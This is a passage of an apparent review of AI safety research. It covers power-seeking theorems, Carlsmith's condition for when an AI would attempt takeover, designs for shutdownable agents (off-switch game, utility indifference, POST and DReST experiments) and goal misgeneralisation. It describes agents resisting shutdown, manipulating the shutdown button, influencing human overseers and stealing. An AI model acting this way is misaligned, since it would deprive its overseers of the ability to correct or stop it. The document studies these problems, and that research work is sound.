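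The third row is weaker because the extra lotteries may never change a choice. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is extra. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and an agent that prefers outcome 2 goes down, so going up and going down are equally likely.

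Tarsney argues that these results are not trivial, because they imply that an agent would give something up or take risks to get a larger set of options, as well as preferring one that comes free. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes happen with probability 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With more resources, it could raise this to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so it would accept a risk of up to 37.5 per cent of ending up with 0 to get the resources. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would go from 0.75 to 0.9, and would accept a risk of only about 17 per cent.

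Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every such case. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome can avoid it with probability 1 in the first branch and about 0.92 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome can get it with probability 0.11 in the first branch and 0.25 in the second. We can't tell which branch offers more useful power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

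This problem matters less if the agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. In the ten-outcome case, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 0.99 would be a huge improvement for the agent that is hard to please, but the agent that is easy to please would gain nothing because it could already be sure of a utility of 1. Tarsney allows for such exceptions, arguing that near-absolute power tempts most agents unless they already have very good prospects or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. If nobody can come close to such power, and pursuing it is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, we may learn fairly little from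 the thesis.

Tarsney's definition also allows several agents to have absolute power over the same outcome at once. If several friends would each go along with any topping another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

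The framework could also include an agent that dislikes seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the weaker kinds of convergence might still hold. But designers know something about their agents and may train them to dislike seeking power. Tarsney's best answer to the objection that this is all too uncertain is that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is reasonable, but the theorems don't show that the chance is 50 per cent.

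### When an agent would seek power

In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith admits to having left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in earlier work. Showing that some part of an agent's motivation favours power is not enough. One has to compare its best plan for getting power with its best alternative. If the agent would value having the power at *T*, dislikes what it must do to get there by *c*, values a failed attempt at *F* and values its best alternative at *B*, then a plan that succeeds with probability *p* is worth attempting when

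$$p(T-c)+(1-p)F>B.$$

The agent needs a long enough horizon for the power to be useful. In Carlsmith's example, an agent asked for coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if that would take longer. Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose a robot that earns 1 at every step could instead spend 100 steps earning nothing and then earn 2 at every step. This is worthwhile only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 1/2, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.993. With γ = 0.99, the robot's return would fall from 100 to about 73.

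Even a patient agent gains little from power unless additional resources keep helping it achieve its goal. If *T* is 100, *F* and *c* are 0, and the best alternative is already worth 99.9, an attempt must be more than 99.9 per cent likely to succeed. An agent that wants as many cups of coffee as possible is much harder to satisfy. The form of power available also matters, since conquering a kingdom may not be worthwhile if the agent would have to destroy it in the process.

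Competing values raise *B* or *c*. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would allow endless checks on the paperclip, but it would mean a month away from home, so this person makes the paperclip and stays home. A dislike of lying or killing has a similar effect. If *T* is 100 and *B* is 90, a dislike worth 10 makes the attempt pointless even if success is certain.

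The attempt must also be likely enough to succeed. With the same *T* and *B*, and with *F* and *c* both 0, the agent should try only if *p* is above 0.9. If failure is worth −100 because people would punish or dismantle the agent, the threshold rises to 0.95. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for catastrophe relies heavily on machines that could take over very easily and in many ways. For such a machine, *p* is close to 1 and there is probably a route it doesn't mind taking, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks a single machine might gain such an advantage if capabilities rose very quickly, but other capable machines could make this harder by improving security and monitoring. This protection would fail if those machines sought power too.

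## Designing agents that do not resist shutdown

The quantities in Carlsmith's condition depend partly on how people design the agent, and the most developed remedies are for the instrumental goal of avoiding shutdown. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) showed why this is difficult. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent has reason to keep people away from the button. If it is worth 15, the agent has reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

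Soares and colleagues want an agent that neither prevents its shutdown button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed. The agent should shut down properly when someone presses the button, ensure that any machines it builds obey the button too, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They doubt that designers can achieve this by adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the incentive to deceive people or block the button.

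### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

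Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best to leave its off switch working, because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

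If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-p)\times 10-0.4p\times 10=6-10p.$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *p* is 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot should act without asking. We would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

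A robot that is certain its action is good has no incentive to wait for the human. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), so even a tiny chance of human error is a reason to bypass the human. If the human never errs, the two options are equally good. If the robot instead thinks the action is good with probability *q*, where *q* is at least 1/2, waiting is better only when *p* is below 1 − *q*, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At *q* = 0.99, the robot defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time.

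Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose belief about the action's worth *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{override}),$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and an override is any decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random. In the original example, a faulty switch that stopped the robot half the time would reduce the value of waiting to 1, and the robot would do better to bypass it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch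 Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

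The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It might be very unsure how to do this, and study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal its designers mistakenly gave it.

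Thorstad is more optimistic. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that an urgent request to shut down is good evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so many agents would want to comply. This is plausible for an agent that cares about the disaster. But for a robot that has learned to go to the upper right corner, the request would be relevant to its goal only as evidence that someone may be about to stop it getting there.

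### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a machine at the first sign that it has turned against people. A very intelligent machine would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead suggested making the machine indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this idea in which the agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let *U*_N be the agent's ordinary utility function and *U*_S one that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets *U*_N. If somebody does, it gets *U*_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, *a*:

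$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The correction is what the agent would have expected to get without a press, minus what it expects to get from shutting down. If these are 10 and 1, the correction is 9, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Since the correction doesn't depend on the second action, the agent still does best by shutting down properly once someone has pressed the button.

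Over a longer run, the correction has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from carrying on, a correction of 9 would give it a strong reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, so the correction must rise to 49.

An agent with this utility function won't sacrifice anything to make someone more or less likely to press the shutdown button. Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as it would if it had the ordinary utility function and were certain that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues found that this creates new problems.

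Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. The project is worth 10 to it without a stop function and 9.99 with one, because the stop function takes a little longer to write. If someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running, *U*_S is −1,000. The correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the agent's total back to 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem, but Soares and colleagues object that it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles.

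The agent may also try to *manage the news*. Suppose it will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. If it instead built a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button would stay unpressed only after heads. The agent's expected utility without a press would then be 10, and the correction would give it 10 after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

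Soares and colleagues think that calculating the correction differently might solve the coin problem. The new calculation would use what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, rather than treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. They consider the machinery problem harder, because the method depends on compensating the agent for damage to its own shutdown behaviour. Designers would also have to define shutdown. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might be dangerous, but dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

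### No preference about how long a run lasts

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out another gap in Armstrong's proposal, which specifies a utility function but gives no method for training an agent to have it. Thornley instead proposes a pattern of choices that designers can reward directly.

A *trajectory* is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *POST* ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

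This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference. An agent that values a short run and a long run at 10 each will prefer the long run if its value rises to 10.01, whereas an agent that satisfies POST will still have no preference if it rises to 1,000. The second agent's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that no single scale of value can represent them.

Suppose such an agent cares only about making paperclips and people want to switch it off. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but would probably let it run for two steps instead of one:

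| | One-step run | Two-step run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each possible run length. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether the run lasts one step or two, so it allows shutdown. Resisting would only gain it a better chance of the longer run, which it doesn't prefer.

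This relies on the assumption that an agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Thornley gives the example of an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel chooses the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley calls an agent *neutral* if it never gives up anything to shift probability between run lengths.

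Thornley argues that an agent can pick run lengths at random without also resisting shutdown at random, because a competent agent will never completely rule out any run length. Both rows of the table leave some chance of each length, so the agent isn't choosing between a short run and a long one, and it allows shutdown every time.

A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Under some further conditions, it adds up the utilities it expects for each run length and ignores how likely each length is. For example, suppose it can either earn its owner $1 now or invest, which earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 gives $1 whether the run lasts one step or two, for a total of $2. Investing gives $0 in a one-step run and $3 in a two-step run, for a total of $3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot affect when they will die.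 Armstrong's agent instead behaves as if it will never have to shut down, and would invest even if it were almost sure to be switched off before the investment paid off.

### Training neutral agents in gridworlds

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called *DReST* (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The agent plays the same small gridworld many times in a row, without any memory of earlier rounds. It collects coins of different values, and can delay the end of the round by stepping on a button. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns the reward

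$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here *k* is the number of run lengths available, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The maximum coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length is *m*. Dividing by *m* lets a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out with the same reward.

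The factor with λ penalises the agent for choosing one length more often than its even share. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent is in its fifth round. If it chooses a length it has chosen four times before, its reward is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81. If it has chosen each length twice, the multiplier is 1, and if it chooses a length it has never chosen, the multiplier is about 1.23. The agent could earn more by alternating, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose at random.

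Researchers score the resulting policies on two measures. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid L=l]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C\mid L=l]}.$$

*C* is the value of the coins collected, *L* is the run length, and the maximum is over all policies. *Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is:

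$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_l P(L=l)\log_2 P(L=l).$$

When the agent can choose between two lengths, neutrality is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Policies that maximise expected return under DReST also maximise usefulness and neutrality.

The first experiments, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that simple agents could learn to be both useful and neutral. These agents learned in a single gridworld, so the results did not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones. In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds of up to five by five squares, using PPO and a similar algorithm called A2C, and then tested them on 200 others. The test gridworlds came from 25 new designs, each in eight orientations. For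 comparison, they trained ordinary agents whose reward was simply the value of the coins. The averages over five training runs were:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report that DReST raised usefulness by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C, although the rounded averages give about 17 per cent for A2C. They had not expected any gain, and suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds, where the ordinary agents did better. The DReST agents were not perfectly neutral. An agent that picked one of two trajectory lengths 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.74 for neutrality.

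Nobody in these gridworlds tries to switch the agent off while it resists. The agent also fully controls how long each run lasts, whereas the argument that neutral agents allow shutdown concerns choices where every length remains possible. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future work to test that step in reinforcement learning agents.

One test of resistance used a small language model trained with DReST on written versions of the gridworlds. The model could influence a human overseer, which gave a higher expected reward, or leave the oversight in place, which gave a higher reward for each given run length. A model trained with ordinary rewards influenced the overseer in 91 per cent of cases, and the DReST model did so in 47 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent should never influence the overseer. A rate of 47 per cent is close to what a model would produce by choosing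 between the two options at random, which Thornley argued competent agents would avoid doing.

### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality has a high *safety tax*, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 4, and one that chooses at random collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The random agent would still have a usefulness of 1, because the measure only compares it with other agents whose runs have the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected value of the coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs.

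This loss should be smaller where the agent can't directly choose its run length, because it can then plan and invest. It can also avoid other kinds of damage. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a neutral robot still has reason to wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. The remaining drawback is that it won't sacrifice anything to keep working longer, even when its owner would want it to. That seems tolerable if the owner controls the switch and can leave the robot on.

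Neutral agents may also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can earn another $100, compared with 1 per cent if it works honestly. Honest work has an expected return of $100 and theft $3. But for any given run length, theft earns a dollar more, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike breaking the law. This works for a $2 theft, but not if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

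A subtler problem arises when the agent would take its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then looks worse for a one-step run but much better for a two-step run, and the totals across the two run lengths are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley concedes that a neutral agent could resist in this case. But surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so Thornley expects the agent to put almost no effort into resisting and therefore to fail.

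Neutral agents can also manage the news, for example by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin lands heads. In Thornley's example, the agent would build the robot if it were free, but a cost of $1 is enough to deter it. Thornley also expects that a neutral agent that wants helpers will copy itself, since copying is easy and the copies will be neutral too. That reply is less convincing for the construction machinery, whose software could be quite simple. A neutral agent has no more reason than Armstrong's agent to spend extra time on a stop function, unless the designers have given it some other reason to care about one.

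All of these replies assume that training has produced an agent that really is neutral. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than a full set of human values, because it is a simple condition and designers can see exactly how long each run lasted. Cullen and colleagues treat this as an untested hypothesis. In their gridworlds, an agent with no preference about run length steps on the button about half the time, but so does an agent that has only learned to step on that kind of button at random. The two agents would behave differently if avoiding shutdown meant locking a door instead.

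## What goal misgeneralisation is and when it can occur

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent skilfully pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. It can happen when the intended and unintended goals require the same behaviour in training, as going to the coin and going to the upper right corner did, because training can then produce an agent with either goal.

### Telling it apart from other failures

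Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world of coloured spheres. The agent gains reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode, and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, so the agent can earn reward by following it.

When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a *capability failure*. Langosco and colleagues caused another in the platform game CoinRun by changing the picture's contrast. But when Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or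 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse here.

The reward function for the spheres was correct. In specification gaming, the feedback is wrong, as when human judges rewarded the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. Shah and colleagues call such feedback incorrect, whereas they call the feedback in goal misgeneralisation underspecified because more than one goal fits it.

This distinction is harder to draw when people supply the rewards, because nobody knows how they would have rated behaviour in situations they never saw. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its designers wanted it to be harmless. If the people rating its answers would have preferred a refusal, this is goal misgeneralisation. But the designers had told them to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice, which would make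 it specification gaming. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking instead whether the main cause was the rewards given in training or the way the system generalised from them, though some failures will have both causes. That seems a better question, since only rewards that were actually given can have affected what the system learned.

### Agents and devices

To separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, we need a way to tell whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, the two kinds of explanation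 are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go, the mechanical explanation is a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is much shorter.

In the formal version, a *device* is a rule that turns observations directly into actions, while an *agent* is a system that we describe by the reward function it pursues. Let τ be a system's trajectory. Its probability under each kind of explanation is an average over all the reward functions *R*, or all the devices *d*, that the observer considers:

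$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here η is the weight that the observer gives each possibility in advance. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Suppose a robot in a maze of 400 squares takes ten steps, each of which is the single best move towards one particular square. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise, and they average over all values of ε between 0 and 1. The average probability of making ten best moves in a row is 1/11. If each square is equally likely to be the goal, *p*_agt is at least 1/400 × 1/11, or 1 in 4,400. A device that moves at random would make the same ten moves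 with a probability of about one in a million.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a gridworld with four balloons as the possible goals. Their devices react only to their own last move and to whatever is in the next square, which still allows about 280 trillion different deterministic rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation:

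| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The clumsy route to the balloon still counts as an agent's, because a simple device would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all. The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a single fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that may change its goal.

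### The test applied to a moved goal

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation gives a probability for each reward function, which helps identify the goal the policy seems to be pursuing.

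They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld, with four kinds of path from random starting points:

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

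The second row shows the misgeneralising policy. Its path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation (the difference between 14.1 and 30), and the policy earns low reward because the goal is somewhere else. The policy in the last row is just as clearly an agent but earns high reward, so it meets only one of the definition's two conditions.

The random steps simulate a policy that has memorised one route and can't navigate anywhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to reach the route, which it can then follow to the end. Guessing each of 50 moves from four directions would give a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither explanation does better than guessing. The device explanation scores slightly better than the other, which makes this a capability failure.

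Langosco and colleagues scripted all these paths, so the results show only that the definition sorts clear cases as intended. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to decide in advance how much weight to give each possible goal, and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. For their trained game-playing agents, they instead propose a goal that plausibly explains the behaviour.

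### A definition for any learning system

Shah and colleagues define learning as choosing one setting of a system's parameters because it scores well on the training data, without referring to reward functions or trajectories. In their account, misgeneralisation can occur whenever two settings both score well on that data but behave differently on other data.

Their simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. It scores each flight by adding its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 if so, 0 if not), each multiplied by a weight. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. She first chooses a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. She then chooses a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and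 a one-stop day flight at 7. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also predict both choices, but an assistant with those weights prefers expensive flights at night. It would book a non-stop night flight at 8 over a non-stop day flight at 4, although Alice would much prefer the day flight.

A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if it would do the task well there after a little tuning, meaning much less effort than learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. In general, goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The flight assistant qualifies because changing its three weights would be enough to make it book the flights Alice wants. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional,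 and it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as "a little".

The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. Suppose the coin is behind a kind of door that the robot can't open and couldn't quickly learn to open, and the robot goes to the upper right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot pursues a goal and earns low reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because their stricter definition excludes cases where the robot would have failed whatever its goal. Here that also excludes a real fault, since the robot would ignore the coin even with the door open. The fault will matter once someone teaches the robot to open doors.

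The two definitions also differ in scope. Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralisation include an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, since it behaved as though its task were to detect rulers. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't cover the classifier because it has no reward function and takes no actions in an environment.

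Another difference concerns trivial goals like the bottle cap's. A robot stuck against a wall behaves consistently with the goal of standing there. Shah and colleagues avoid such cases by choosing examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, but anyone applying the definition must judge which tasks are trivial. The agents-and-devices test can settle this by calculation, although the result depends on weights chosen in advance.

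### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to teach a robust skill. An agent that always sees the same maze tends to memorise a sequence of moves and gets lost in a new one. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Training can easily meet both conditions, because it may vary a great deal in some respects and not at all in others. The CoinRun agents, for example, trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far end.

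The proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise this by classifying *levels* (particular layouts of an environment). In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of optimal on the intended goal by more than a set amount *C*.

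Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the share of distinguishing levels is α in training and later rises to β. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no greater than ε, training may produce this policy. After the shift, the same policy can lose more than β*C* on average. For example, if 2 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.02 on average in training. If the share later rises to 90 per cent and *C* is 0.5, its average loss can exceed 0.45.

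The theorem proves that such a policy can be good enough to pass training, but not that training will find it. Langosco and colleagues also say that their conditions are not sufficient. They consider both conditions easy to meet in realistic tasks, so whether goal misgeneralisation occurs depends mostly on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training algorithm, which are their tendencies to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same data.

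### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal. The corner is in the same place in every picture, whereas the robot has to learn what a coin looks like. A proxy may also be *denser*, meaning that the agent gets more frequent chances to achieve it.

A 2010 experiment shows how much a dense proxy can help. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simple learning agent on a six-by-six grid with two boxes of food. To eat, it had to find a closed box, open it and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. They tried 54,000 reward functions and measured how much the agent ate in its lifetime under each. The best one made both eating and opening a box rewarding. Agents trained with it ran back and forth between the two boxes, while agents whose reward depended only on eating mostly waited beside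 one box for it to close again. Some reward functions encouraged opening boxes so strongly that the agents didn't take the time to eat.

An agent with limited experience can therefore do better at the intended goal by learning from a proxy. But Singh and colleagues included the proxy in the reward, so their experiment does not show that an agent rewarded only for eating would come to value opening boxes for its own sake.

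Langosco and colleagues, following Singh and colleagues, also compare goal misgeneralisation to human evolution, in which food and love are the proxies for genetic fitness. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that people alive today were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs.

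Pope also points out that evolution selects genes, which build a brain with its own reward circuitry. The brain then learns from that circuitry, which contains no measure of genetic fitness. Pope roughly estimates that a brain makes over a billion updates for each one evolution makes. PPO, by contrast, uses the designers' reward to directly adjust the network that chooses the actions. These differences make evolution poor evidence about how often trained agents will misgeneralise, but it still illustrates well Turner's more limited point that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another.

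### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The flight assistant had to work out Alice's preferences from her choices. This is an instance of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why more than one reward function may fit the same behaviour. The first is harmless, because changes such as doubling every reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. The second, *experimental unidentifiability*, arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions whose best behaviour differs elsewhere.

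Langosco and colleagues see the same ambiguity in goal misgeneralisation. An observer who watches the trained robot only while the coin is in its usual corner can't tell which goal the robot has learned. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the right environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, sometimes with only a few. For the robot, this would mean observing it with the coin somewhere else.

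Their result assumes that the observed agent behaves optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that without some assumption about how an agent plans, its behaviour does not determine its reward function, even if we observe it in many tasks. A robot that always goes to the corner might want to be there and plan well, or it might want to avoid the corner and plan as badly as possible. The agents-and-devices test favours the first explanation because it assumes that an agent's mistakes are random. This is reasonable for a robot on a small floor, but an agent that makes systematic planning errors could easily appear to have a goal it doesn't have.

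## Experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in games adapted from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agents received only the screen's pixels as input and typically trained with PPO for 200 million steps. The researchers then changed one feature of the game and watched each agent play the new version without further training.

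### The coin at the end of the level

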